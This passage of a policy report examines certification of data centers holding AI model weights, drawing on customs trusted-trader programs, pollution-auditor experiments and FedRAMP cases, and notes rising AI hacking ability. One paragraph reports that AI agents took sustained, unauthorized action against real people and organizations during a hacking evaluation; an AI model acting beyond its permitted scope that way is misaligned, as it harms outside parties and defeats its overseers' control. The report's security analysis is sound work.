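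Tests on real products show a smaller jump. The security company Irregular tests whether models can find unknown flaws in actual software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on hard challenges rose from 17 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent with GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any in the top "elite" category. The defenses at SL4 and SL5 should present problems more like these challenges, and some, such as a locked room with two guards, are not software problems.

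Safeguards on commercial models will keep many criminals from using them this way, but only temporarily. In mid-2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI already had access to GPT-6 Astra by late September 2026. If the gap stays the same, a comparable open model would arrive by about the end of April 2027. AISI cautions that open models might not match the latest jumps so quickly.

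Every standard discussed here assumes that the approved encryption works, and AI has also undermined that assumption. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public. NIST's newer post-quantum standards are unaffected because they rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

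An operator could pass a FedRAMP assessment while relying on encryption that someone already knows how to weaken. The SL5 Standard requires links between sites to use two encryption devices from different makers. This protects against a fault in one product, but both may use the same flawed algorithm. An attacker who recorded encrypted weights as they moved between data centers might also be able to decrypt them later, though the model would be less valuable by then.

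Hardware verification may have the same problem, because a chip proves its identity and location with a digital signature. It is not publicly known whether the weaknesses affect the signatures that today's chips use. If they do, a smuggler might be able to forge a chip's replies, and a chipmaker cannot always change a signature method built into hardware.

### What an annual certificate is worth

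An annual assessment measures an operator's defenses against the attackers of one particular month. AISI tracks how attackers are improving by estimating the length of hacking tasks, measured by how long they take human experts, that models can complete with 80 percent reliability. In February 2026 it calculated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Even at the February rate, the growth over the life of a one-year certificate would be:

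2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9

By the time the certificate expired, models could handle tasks nearly six times as long as those they could handle on the day of the assessment. The chance of a break-in does not rise in proportion, because some defenses do not depend on the attacker's skill and defenders can use the same models to find their own flaws. But FedRAMP's traditional 30-day deadline for fixing a serious flaw seems very long when a model can work through an entire network in an afternoon.

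Some parts of a certificate would stay valid longer than others. An isolated network should remain a strong defense for years because it has no outside connection for an attacker to exploit. A hardware limit on output rates should also last, provided that the weights have no other way out, because the time needed to extract them depends mainly on their size and the permitted rate. Software settings, lists of known flaws and alarms tuned to past attacks go out of date much faster. A sensible scheme would check buildings and isolation once a year, test software continuously, and require a new assessment after events such as the release of a much stronger hacking model or the discovery of a flaw in approved encryption.

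Continuous testing need not be expensive. At $168 a run, a weekly attack by an AI model would cost about $8,700 a year in computing. The total would be higher because a real data center is larger than AISI's test network and the assessor would need staff to supervise. Supervision is essential because AI agents can act outside the bounds of a test. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations during a routine hacking evaluation. An operator would reasonably refuse to allow such an agent near its customers' data without strict limits on which systems it could reach.

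The best test of a standard would be to try to steal something from operators that meet it. An assessor could place a dummy file in a working data center, with the same size and protection as a frontier model. Attackers would then try to get it out, using the strongest available models with their safeguards off. Some teams would start from outside and others with an ordinary employee's login, because insiders are part of the threat from SL3 upward. The operator's security staff would know that tests took place during the year but not when. The assessor would record whether the attackers got the file out, how long they took and whether anyone noticed.

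Running the same attacks on operators that do not meet the standard would show how much difference the standard makes. If the attacks succeeded about as often against certified operators as against uncertified ones, certification would do little to protect weights, however carefully assessors had checked the paperwork. An operator can also learn what to fix from a single successful theft.

A test in which every attack failed would be harder to interpret. An attacker with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt would fail 12 times in a row about 28 percent of the time, and 30 times in a row about 4 percent of the time, so assessors would need dozens of attempts to rule out that rate. A 10 percent chance is still a serious risk for a file that a thief needs to copy only once. Private testers also cannot imitate a state that spends years placing an agent on the staff or altering equipment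 at the factory. Thiergart has suggested that US intelligence agencies help test the defenses of AI laboratories. The agencies would imitate such a state better than any accredited assessor, but a foreign operator might hesitate to let them test its data center.

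## What customs programs show about checking and compliance

BIS is not known to have certified any data centers, so nobody can yet test security at certified sites by staging thefts. Customs agencies have been easing inspections for trusted companies for a quarter century. Their experience can show how closely officials check the companies they trust, and perhaps whether those companies break the rules less often than others. The American program, CTPAT, is the best documented because GAO has audited it repeatedly.

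### How a company joins CTPAT

CBP, the US customs agency, created CTPAT two months after the September 11 attacks. It feared terrorists would hide a weapon in a shipping container, and it could not open every container without halting trade. By August 2025 the program had almost 11,000 members, according to GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026). Importers made up 30 percent, and the others included trucking companies, foreign factories, customs brokers, airlines and shipping lines.

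A company applies by submitting a security profile, a written account of how it protects its cargo. CBP compares the profile with minimum criteria in 12 areas, including cybersecurity, staff screening and the choice of business partners. Many of the criteria call for a written procedure, such as one for controlling container seals or withdrawing identification badges. CBP also checks the company's record of customs violations.

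Members then fall into three tiers, depending on how much CBP has checked:

| Tier | What CBP has checked | Typical benefit for an importer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, certified | The written profile and the customs record | A small cut in the risk score of its shipments |
| 2, validated | The company's actual practices, through a visit | A larger cut and fewer examinations |
| 3, exceeding | Practices that go beyond the minimum | Further cuts and faster release of cargo |

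The risk score comes from a computer system that rates every arriving shipment and helps CBP decide which to examine. Membership lowers the score. In fiscal year 2007, CBP examined other importers' cargo 3.5 times as often as member importers' cargo, according to GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2008). Members can also use faster lanes at land borders, and 45 other countries inspect members' goods less often under agreements with CBP.

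CBP calls its visit to a company a validation. The law requires CBP to validate a company within a year of certifying it, "to the extent practicable", and to repeat the visit at least every four years. A company can therefore receive Tier 1 benefits for a year or more before any official sees its premises.

### Twenty years of audits

In the program's first two years, CBP gave companies benefits as soon as it received their signed agreements, without reading their paperwork. GAO's *Cargo Security* (2005) reports that in February 2004 CBP began reviewing companies' profiles and violation records before granting benefits. CBP had planned to validate every member through a visit within three years of certification, but by November 2004 it had validated only 409 of about 4,200 certified members (roughly 10 percent). Membership had grown from about 1,700 companies to 7,312 in less than two years,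 and CBP's 40 specialists could not keep up.

The visits were not very demanding. The specialist and the company agreed in advance which security measures to look at and which sites to visit. CBP had no minimum standard for a validation and discouraged checklists, because it did not want to appear to be conducting an audit. One team assessing a major retailer visited facilities in Central America, although the retailer imported the vast majority of its goods from Asia.

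CBP objected that GAO was placing too much emphasis on validation. It said CTPAT was a voluntary partnership and only one of several layers of protection. GAO replied that layers work only if officials use each one properly. That point applies even more strongly to data centers. CTPAT membership makes a port inspection less likely, so a poor validation visit also weakens the protection that inspections provide, whereas a certified data center operator would skip the license review altogether.

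By the end of 2007, CBP had 156 specialists and had validated 79 percent of its certified members. It had largely solved the problem of too few visits, but GAO still found weak evidence that members met the criteria. On-site visits lasted 4 to 12 hours, and companies got 30 days' notice and an agenda. The specialist filled in an electronic questionnaire that ranged from about 250 to more than 900 lines. Every answer defaulted to "no", so a "no" could mean that the company lacked a security measure, the question did not apply, or the specialist had skipped it.

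CBP considered it impractical to test whether the measures worked, because the program was voluntary and CBP had limited staff and little authority over companies abroad. Some members audited their own security, but the 11 specialists GAO interviewed did not use the results. CBP also told companies they were eligible for higher tiers before they had made the fixes a specialist required, and it had no regular process for checking whether they made them later.

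Over the same period, CBP reported that 98 percent of members complied with the program's security guidelines. The rate could have been that high because members were careful or because the visits were easy to pass, and CBP's records were too poor to determine which.

A new version of the program's database, introduced in August 2015, then made the records worse. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2017) reports that the software wrongly changed the dates of members' certifications and security profiles, so staff at each field office had to work out by hand which visits were due and keep their own lists in their own format. With these lists, GAO found, the offices were completing the required visits on time. But CBP's data on how often it examined members' cargo had probably been unreliable since 2012, so the agency could not show that members were getting the lighter treatment it advertised.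 CBP finished correcting the errors in members' accounts in March 2019.

The 2026 audit found that the criteria had gone out of date. The law requires CBP to review them every year, but CBP could not document any reviews since 2020. Officials said the 2020 update was the first since 2001, although GAO's 2008 report lists new criteria for nine kinds of member between 2005 and 2007. Either way, most of the criteria stayed the same for more than a decade. That is a long time even for rules about seals and fences, and a standard for protecting model weights would be useless after ten years without an update, given how quickly AI models are getting better at hacking.

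CBP also learned little from its failures. Its guidance tells staff to analyze every security incident involving a member to find out what went wrong and who was responsible, but GAO counted 35 such analyses in five years, for an estimated 2,200 incidents. Officials said their practice had changed and the guidance was outdated.

CBP has improved since 2001. It now visits members and keeps track of the visits, but its checks remain shallow. They can establish that a company has a written procedure for container seals, but they reveal much less about whether a smuggler could get around it. CBP's 2025 work plan even includes virtual visits, in which a specialist sees only what the company shows on camera.

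### What $3,700 a member pays for

CTPAT's resources explain much of this. In 2025 it had 157 employees and a budget of $40.5 million:

11,000 members ÷ 157 employees ≈ 70 members per employee

$40,500,000 ÷ 11,000 members ≈ $3,700 per member a year

In 2007 the program spent about $55 million on 7,948 certified members, or $6,900 each. Spending per member has therefore fallen by nearly half, even before adjusting for inflation. At that time CBP planned for each specialist to do 20 validations a year, which leaves a little over two weeks for each one, including preparation, travel and the report. If CBP repeats the validation every four years, a member gets about half a week of a specialist's time per year.

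A government with only a few dozen data centers to check could do far better than customs programs do. If it had certified 40, for example, each might get an eight-week visit every year from a team of six inspectors, who would examine the network, servers, building, staff and customer records. That would take 48 inspector-weeks per data center. Staging break-ins and checking that the operator had fixed earlier faults might take another 24.

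40 data centers × 72 weeks of work = 2,880 weeks

2,880 weeks ÷ 44 working weeks per inspector ≈ 65 inspectors

CTPAT's budget is about $258,000 per employee, so 65 inspectors would cost $17 million a year, or $34 million if people with the right skills cost twice as much. Either amount is less than CTPAT's present budget and would give each data center more than 100 times as much attention as a CTPAT member gets. These inputs are guesses, but there is plenty of room for error, because even $100 million a year would be little more than 1 percent of the $8 billion in extra chips that one certified operator could have installed in a country under the AI Diffusion Rule.

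Shallow checks are therefore avoidable in a trusted-operator program, but they become likely when membership grows faster than the number of inspectors. To check 400 data centers as thoroughly, the government would need about 650 inspectors, and it would face pressure to shorten the visits instead. It could avoid CBP's early mistake by certifying data centers only after inspecting them, even if that meant a waiting list.

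A certifying agency would also have to plan for security incidents at the data centers it certifies. The law requires CBP to match CTPAT's resources to its expected workload every year, but officials told GAO they had not known of this requirement. They had not estimated how much work security incidents would create, partly because they did not expect members to be involved in any. A certifying agency that makes the same assumption will have nobody free to investigate when a trusted operator loses a model's weights.

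More money does not get inspectors into another country, either. In 2008, China was refusing to let CBP staff carry out validations there. CBP had begun a pilot with private auditors the year before, but auditors paid by the companies they check have a conflict of interest. CBP could hardly stop Americans from importing Chinese goods, but a government could refuse to certify data centers in any country that kept its inspectors out.

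### What the incident figures cover

CBP's data on smuggling and other violations seem to show that members behave very well. In fiscal years 2020 through 2024, CBP recorded about 215,000 security incidents in the cargo supply chain, such as seizures of drugs or counterfeit goods. Members were involved in an estimated 2,200 of them, about 1 percent, even though they brought in more than 51 percent of US imports by value in fiscal year 2023. Those 2,200 incidents involved only 480 member companies, roughly 4 percent of the membership.

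Much of the gap disappears on a closer look at the 215,000. Express consignments, the door-to-door deliveries of courier companies, made up 81 percent of them. A courier's plane may carry thousands of small parcels from thousands of senders, and each seized parcel can count as an incident. Without express consignments, about 41,000 incidents remain:

2,200 ÷ 41,000 ≈ 5 percent

The members' true share of that group could be lower, because some of their 2,200 incidents may have involved express consignments too.

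CBP also left many violations out of the members' total. Counterfeit goods were the most common type of incident overall, at 39 percent. But CBP's log of members' incidents contained just two intellectual property violations from 2020 through 2023, then 374 in 2024. CBP officials said the program had begun logging small trademark violations and the chemicals used to make fentanyl at about that time. Members' recorded incidents quadrupled in a year, probably more because of the new logging rules than because of any change in behavior.

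| Comparison | Members' share |
|---|---|
| All recorded incidents, 2020–2024 | About 1% |
| The same, without express consignments | At most about 5% |
| Incidents in 2024 only, without express consignments | At most about 9% |
| Imports by value, 2023 | More than 51% |

Even the fuller 2024 log covers only what headquarters staff notice when they search CBP's seizure records. It leaves out incidents that field offices discover or that members report themselves. CBP keeps these as written notes in another system, and officials could not tell GAO how many there were. The seizure records also leave out violations in which CBP seized nothing.

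Other errors make members look worse. Staff create an entry for every member connected with a shipment, sometimes before they know which one was at fault, and some entries are duplicates. An airline can appear in the log because one of its customers hid drugs in a box. GAO allowed for these problems and considered the data good enough for approximate totals. But with so many gaps and duplicates, the totals are a poor measure of how well members protect their cargo.

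Import value is also a poor measure of the number of opportunities to break the rules. A container of phones worth $2 million is one shipment, while the same value in $1,000 parcels is 2,000 shipments. If one shipment in 1,000 contained something illegal, the parcels would produce two incidents on average and the phones almost none. Large importers of valuable goods could therefore account for half of all imports by value but a far smaller share of shipments.

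### How lighter inspection hides violations

The benefit that CBP gives its members also makes their violations harder to find. If CBP chooses shipments at random and every inspection finds whatever is there, then:

violations found = shipments × share that break the rules × share that CBP inspects

The table applies this to invented groups of equal size. CBP inspects members 3.5 times less often, as it did in 2007.

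| | Nonmembers | Members who break the rules equally often | Members who break the rules twice as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Shipments that break the rules | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share inspected | 7% | 2% | 2% |
| Violations found | 70 | 20 | 40 |
| Violations missed | 930 | 980 | 1,960 |

Members in the last column break the rules twice as often as nonmembers, but judging by the violations found, they appear to break them only slightly more than half as often. An official who saw only those violations might conclude that members should be inspected even less, which would leave more of their violations undetected.

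The same correction can be applied roughly to the real figures. If CBP had inspected members as often as other companies, their share of incidents would have been about 17 percent instead of 5 percent, and about 25 percent instead of 9 percent in 2024. These estimates are unreliable because the inspection ratio is nearly 20 years old and covers only importers, and because many CBP seizures result from intelligence rather than random selection. Still, both are well below 51 percent. Members may be more careful than other companies, or the remaining gap may come from comparing a share of incidents with a share of value.

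Even if members are more careful, CTPAT may not be the reason. CBP checks a company's record before admitting it, so members start out with better records than nonmembers. Companies with strong security also find it cheaper to join. *Securing the Containerized Supply Chain* (Bakshi and Gans, 2010) cites a University of Virginia survey that provides some evidence that membership changes behavior. Importers reported spending an average of about $66,000 on compliance in 2005, compared with $35,000 on security in their last full year before joining. But only 29 percent of the companies surveyed replied, and higher spending does not always mean better security.

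The survey also shows that the reward can be uncertain. Only 35 percent of the importers who answered said CBP was inspecting them less often than before, while 44 percent saw no change. CBP had increased inspections of everyone after 2001, so many members may have avoided an increase without noticing it.

Statistics on certified data centers would have the same problem. If certified operators no longer needed a license for each order, officials would check them less often and would probably find fewer violations, whether or not the operators had become more honest.

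### Europe's trusted traders

The European Union's Authorised Economic Operator (AEO) program covers an even larger share of EU trade than CTPAT does of US trade. AEOs handle more than 80 percent of EU exports and about three-quarters of imports, according to The Irish Times' *Trusted traders scheme need more clarity, European auditors warn* (2023). At that scale, sorting companies by risk helps inspectors less than it seems to, because a smuggler who uses a trusted company can hide goods among most of the EU's imports.

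The European Court of Auditors (2023) examined how five EU member states ran the program. It judged that the program makes lawful trade easier and supply chains more secure, but it found "uneven implementation" across countries. Ireland did well overall, with some flaws.

The auditors also criticized the way the European Commission measured results. According to Agence Europe's *Court of Auditors says that common transit system is not correctly applied*, national governments did not have to send it data, and the number that did varied between 9 and 26 of the EU's 27 members. Data from nine countries is weak evidence about the rest, especially if the countries that monitor their companies least are also the least likely to report. The Commission said it would address the problem. It later proposed changing the rules, and a European Parliament draft report on the reform quotes the Commission's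 concern about "divergent national practices" and the difficulty of monitoring whether AEOs comply.

Uneven standards in one country can weaken controls in another. CTPAT and the European program accept each other's findings, so a lenient approval in Europe may lead to fewer inspections at an American port. If the United States and Singapore agreed to recognize each other's trusted data centers, the certificate would be only as strict as the more lenient country's standards. They could reduce this risk by jointly inspecting randomly selected sites.

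### How an attacker chooses a target

The calculations so far assume smugglers are spread evenly among companies, but a smuggler who knows how CBP treats CTPAT members can choose where to hide. Bakshi and Gans model CTPAT as a game in which the players move in turn. CBP first decides how often and how thoroughly to inspect cargo, how often to audit members and how heavily to punish those who cheat. Companies then decide whether to join. Finally, terrorists, who can mount only one attack, pick the container that gives them the best chance of success.

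That chance depends on three numbers. Let *x* be the probability that a weapon gets past the company's own security and the basic scan at the port, *p* the probability that CBP then examines the container closely, and *e* the probability that a close examination misses the weapon. The attacker succeeds with probability:

x × (1 − p × (1 − e))

CBP does best if it makes this the same for every container it examines. Otherwise it could move inspectors from the harder targets to the easier ones and lower the attacker's best chance. If *t* is the level it can achieve with the inspectors it has, the right inspection rate for each container is:

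p = (1 − t/x) ÷ (1 − e)

Containers with an *x* below *t* need no close examination. Suppose that *t* and *e* are both 20 percent, and that *x* is 50 percent for an ordinary company's containers and 25 percent for those of a member with good security. CBP should then examine 75 percent of the ordinary company's containers but only 25 percent of the member's. The attacker's chance is 20 percent either way. It therefore makes sense to inspect members less often, provided that their security really is better.

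Now suppose that one member has good paperwork but no better security than an ordinary company. Its *x* is really 50 percent, but CBP still examines only 25 percent of its containers:

0.5 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.8) = 0.4

The attacker's chance doubles to 40 percent. An attacker who can identify that member will choose it over every other company, so one careless member can cancel out the improvements made by hundreds of careful ones. An average compliance rate of 98 percent therefore gives little protection against an attacker who looks for the other 2 percent.

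In the model, audits keep members honest. A company will comply if the penalty it can expect is larger than the money it would save by cheating:

chance of an audit each year × chance that the audit finds the problem × penalty > yearly savings

The importers in the Virginia survey spent about $31,000 more a year after joining. If cheating would save roughly that much, and CBP audits each member once every four years, the penalty must be at least $125,000 to deter cheating. This assumes, as Bakshi and Gans do, that an audit always discovers cheating. GAO describes short visits arranged a month ahead, which suggests that audits can miss it. If a visit caught cheating only one time in five, the penalty would have to exceed $600,000. An agency can therefore make up for weak audits with heavier penalties, but only if companies believe it will impose them.

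The model fits weight theft well, because a thief needs to copy the weights only once and can look for the weakest operator that holds them. It fits diversion less well, because smugglers can use a careless certified operator repeatedly. Each careless operator therefore does more damage, but officials also get more chances to notice. The model also assumes that attackers know how likely they are to succeed, while real attackers have to guess and some will guess wrong.

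Bakshi and Gans find that CBP can sometimes gain by inspecting nonmembers' containers more often than security requires, because the delays push companies to join the program. They also find that membership falls as inspection capacity grows, since shorter queues make membership less valuable. BIS would be similarly tempted to keep ordinary licensing slow to attract operators to certification. Growth in the number of certified operators could then reflect frustration with licensing rather than confidence in the standard.

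### A study that could give an answer

Customs experience is good evidence about audit depth. CBP has run a trusted-company program for more than 20 years without regularly testing whether its members' security works, and it found that acceptable because it had thousands of members and a small staff. The evidence about compliance is much weaker, because CBP's figures are consistent with members being much more careful than other companies, slightly more careful, or no more careful.

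Customs agencies could test whether members break the rules less often than nonmembers by using inspections they already have the power to make. CBP says that any shipment may face a random inspection. It could inspect members and nonmembers at the same random rate, keep the results separate from seizures that began with a tip, and compare shipments of the same kind. If one in 1,000 nonmember shipments broke the rules and member shipments did so half as often, CBP would need about 47,000 random inspections in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is a lot of work, but the total of about 94,000 inspections would equal less than 1 percent of the 11 million containers that arrived by sea in fiscal year 2007.

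This would show whether members are better, but not whether membership is the reason. To test that, CBP could have visited companies in random order in 2004, when it was able to visit only a tenth of its certified members. It could then have compared visited companies with similar ones still waiting, to see whether the visits reduced violations. Instead, it chose companies according to risk, which was reasonable for security but meant that the visited companies differed from the others from the start.

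Staged smuggling attempts would measure how often the system misses contraband, which inspections cannot do. Bakshi and Gans mention that ABC News journalists twice shipped nuclear material into the United States in cargo containers, and that GAO investigators twice used forged documents to bring radioactive material across land borders. These four successes prove that the system can fail, but not how often it does. To learn whether CTPAT helps, investigators would have to make many attempts through both members and nonmembers, and count the attempts that were caught as well as those that got through.

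Random inspection of real cases would not work for data centers, because there are too few operators. If each of 40 data centers had a 2 percent chance of losing a model's weights in a given year, they would average less than one theft a year. Even if certification halved that rate, decades might pass before anyone could be sure, and some thefts would stay hidden. The study would have to rely on staged attempts, such as trying to steal a dummy file. To test for diversion, investigators could pose as a company with a concealed Chinese parent and try to rent more computing power than the rules allow without a license.

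BIS could combine this with a lottery. If 40 qualified operators applied, BIS would choose 20 at random to certify in the first year. The other 20 would keep buying chips under ordinary licenses and join a year later. The same testers would attack both groups before BIS issued the first certificates and again at the end of the year, without knowing which operators were certified.

With 40 operators, the study could detect only a large effect. If the testers stole the dummy file from 12 of the 20 uncertified operators and 4 of the 20 certified ones, a gap that wide would arise by luck only about 2 percent of the time. If they stole it from 12 and 8, the gap would arise by luck about a third of the time, and BIS would need to repeat the tests over several years. The lottery is possible only while some qualified operators are still waiting for certificates, so BIS would have to plan the study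 before it issued the first ones.

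## Whether auditors stay independent

Staged thefts and random inspections are informative only if the people who carry them out report what they find. Capture is the drift of an auditor or regulator toward serving the companies it should be checking. It does not require bribery, since an assessor may simply learn that lenient reports bring repeat business. It can happen in three ways:

- The audited company pays the auditor, who risks losing a client by reporting bad news.
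- The regulator comes to depend on the company, for example because other government departments already use its product.
- Staff move between them, so an official may hesitate to anger a future employer.

CTPAT avoids the payment problem by sending government employees, although their visits were shallow. Under Supplement No. 10, data center operators would presumably have hired their FedRAMP assessors in the usual way, and FedRAMP is vulnerable to all three problems.

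### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting plants to get an annual audit from a private firm, which measures pollution in three seasons and reports to the state regulator. Plants chose and paid their own auditors, although the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, could bar auditors who filed false reports, and let no firm audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

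Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe an experiment they ran with the regulator. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the existing system, and the other got a new one:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, from a central fund.
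3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. Under the new system, such false reports fell by about 80 percent.

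Some firms that audited plants in both groups at the same time reported more honestly under the new system. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not from a better choice of firms. Any scheme that relies on accreditation is at risk, because a competent firm can still skew its reports to favor a paying client.

Plants under the new system also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28 percent. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator usually saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit, so even with honest audits the other plants had little reason to clean up.

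Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they had not randomized its timing. They also measured the effects for only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015, using software so that neither officials nor auditors could choose who audited whom. India's national audit rules of August 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

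### Who pays, who returns and who has training

In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some trapped behind locked exits. Auditors had certified the factory's working conditions weeks earlier. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, cite the case as a reason to study what affects auditors' reports. They analyzed nearly 17,000 audits that one large auditing company carried out in 66 countries for brands and retailers. They compared audits of the same factory, so permanent differences between factories could not explain the results.

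| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| A member of the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained member had taken one more training course | About 2% more |
| The team was all women, instead of all men | 6% more |
| The team included both men and women, instead of only men | 7% more |
| The visit was unannounced | No clear difference |

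The average audit found 6.5 violations, so these effects are small. They are also less certain than the Gujarat results, because nobody independently checked how many violations each factory had. When the factory paid, auditors may have reported fewer violations because they were more lenient or because the factory had prepared better.

But a count of violations treats a missing sign and a locked exit alike, and a thief may need only one flaw.

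### How FedRAMP assessors get their work

FedRAMP has relied on outside assessors since its creation in 2011. A firm has traditionally needed accreditation from A2LA, a nonprofit that checks laboratories and inspection firms against international standards, and then recognition from FedRAMP. The cloud company chooses and pays its assessor, just as the plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, told the investigative news organization ProPublica that this arrangement creates no "inherent conflict of interest" for auditors who meet professional standards. Gujarat's auditors also had professional qualifications and government certification.

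According to ProPublica's 2026 investigation, FedRAMP encouraged assessors to tell its reviewers in confidence about concerns that they would not raise with clients or put in official reports. This revealed some problems, but it also meant that FedRAMP could not rely on a written assessment alone.

FedRAMP is changing how it uses assessors. Its *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June that FedRAMP 20x, a new route to certification based on more measurable evidence, was open to cloud providers generally. Under FedRAMP's 2026 rules, assessors no longer write a separate assessment report or recommend whether to certify a provider. They take part in FedRAMP's review alongside the provider and explain their findings and concerns. They may give the provider general advice, but they can't tell it exactly what to do to pass.

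Assessors no longer make an overall recommendation, so a provider can't pay them for a favorable one. Questioning assessors directly may also bring out concerns they once raised only in private, although the provider paying them will take part too. The drawback is that no outside firm has to sign a conclusion, which leaves more of the judgment to FedRAMP. ProPublica found that the program had about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. The provider apparently still chooses and pays the assessor.

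These changes would complicate any revival of Supplement No. 10 and its annual attestation. The supplement required FedRAMP High, which is now called Class D, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). In September 2026, FedRAMP was still asking for comments on how to develop 20x for Class D. FedRAMP will stop accepting new certifications under its traditional rules on June 11, 2027. BIS would have to decide which version of FedRAMP to use and what the assessor should attest.

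### A product too widely used to reject

ProPublica investigated GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data. The Justice Department began using it in 2020, after an assessor and the department itself had reviewed it. FedRAMP then asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where the service encrypted data as it moved between servers. FedRAMP's reviewers never got the detail they wanted, although Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation.

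A former reviewer told ProPublica that both assessors Microsoft hired, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted they could not get enough information for a proper assessment. Kratos still recommended the product, though it denies that it would ever approve something it could not fully vet. FedRAMP considered Kratos too lenient with Microsoft and put it on a corrective action plan, the first step toward losing its accreditation.

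In October 2023, after 480 hours of review, FedRAMP told Microsoft it was ending the authorization process for GCC High. By then the Justice Department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, had approved the product, and other agencies and defense contractors were using it. Rogers pressed FedRAMP to finish the review. A new team examined only two of the package's many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway in December 2024, with a warning to agencies. An internal summary gave as a reason that a refusal would affect the agencies already using the product.

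Rogers joined Microsoft in 2025, and Lisa Monaco joined later. As deputy attorney general, Monaco had launched an effort to pursue contractors over poor cybersecurity. Microsoft says that Rogers' hiring was unrelated to the approval and that both hirings followed ethics rules. ProPublica does not show that the prospect of a job influenced any decision. Dependence better explains the outcome, because FedRAMP's reviewers gave it as a reason in writing.

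FedRAMP made the mistake of letting agencies use the product while it was still reviewing it. BIS's 2024 rule avoided this for new data centers by requiring approval before delivery. But BIS would face the same pressure to approve at the next annual assessment, when government departments and companies might already be relying on the data center. BIS's parent, the Commerce Department, would also have mixed motives, because it promotes American AI exports.

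### The 2023 email theft

In 2023, Chinese state hackers broke into GCC, the lower-cost version of Microsoft's government cloud, which FedRAMP had authorized. They stole emails from several senior officials, including the commerce secretary.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major cyberattacks, concluded in 2024 that the 2023 Microsoft Exchange hack "was preventable and should never have occurred". It blamed a cascade of avoidable errors and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate, as quoted by Schneier (2024) in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*. The hackers had a stolen signing key from 2016, according to Global Relay's *CSRB says Microsoft security culture ‘inadequate’ after US government systems breached*. Microsoft's systems use such keys to confirm that a user has logged in, so anyone with one can forge that confirmation.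 The key came from the consumer login system but also gave access to business accounts. The State Department noticed the intrusion and told Microsoft.

FedRAMP's authorization covered the government service, and the assessment probably didn't include the consumer login system. An assessor with a wider remit could have found two of the faults. A list of every key the service accepted, with dates, would have shown that one was seven years old. Trying to open a test business account with a consumer credential would have shown that the two systems were not properly separated. The theft itself would have been much harder to detect, as with model weights.

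There is no public evidence that a lenient assessor caused this failure. Even a completely independent assessor would have missed the same faults if FedRAMP's rules had limited the assessment to the government service. A data center's assessment should therefore cover every login system and key that can give access to the weights, even those that another part of the company runs.

### Engineers in China

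In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had been using engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Defense Department computer systems. Americans with security clearances, known as "digital escorts", supervised the work but often lacked the technical skill to judge it. This was a serious weakness, but ProPublica did not report any known theft.

Since 2011, cloud companies selling to the government have had to explain how they would ensure that staff working with federal data had the right authorization and background checks. The escorts helped meet that requirement on paper. ProPublica later obtained a security plan that Microsoft had given the Defense Department, and it did not mention foreign engineers. Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement.

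An audit could easily have found this. An assessor could have picked 50 maintenance sessions at random, asked who wrote the commands in each and where that person was, and had the escorts explain what the commands did. But an assessor who only compared the written plan with the rules would have found a cleared American responsible for every session. The Defense Department has since banned the use of staff based in China and now requires records of the maintenance that foreign engineers perform, which auditors will be able to sample.

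Microsoft used a similar arrangement in GCC and says it disclosed the details in its FedRAMP documents. If so, the government already had the information, and a more independent assessor would have added little unless officials read the report.

Honest assessors can also be fooled. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced charges against a former Accenture employee who allegedly hid a cloud platform's faults from assessors and told colleagues to conceal them during demonstrations. The former employee has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture, which says it reported the matter itself.

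### Inspectors who work on site

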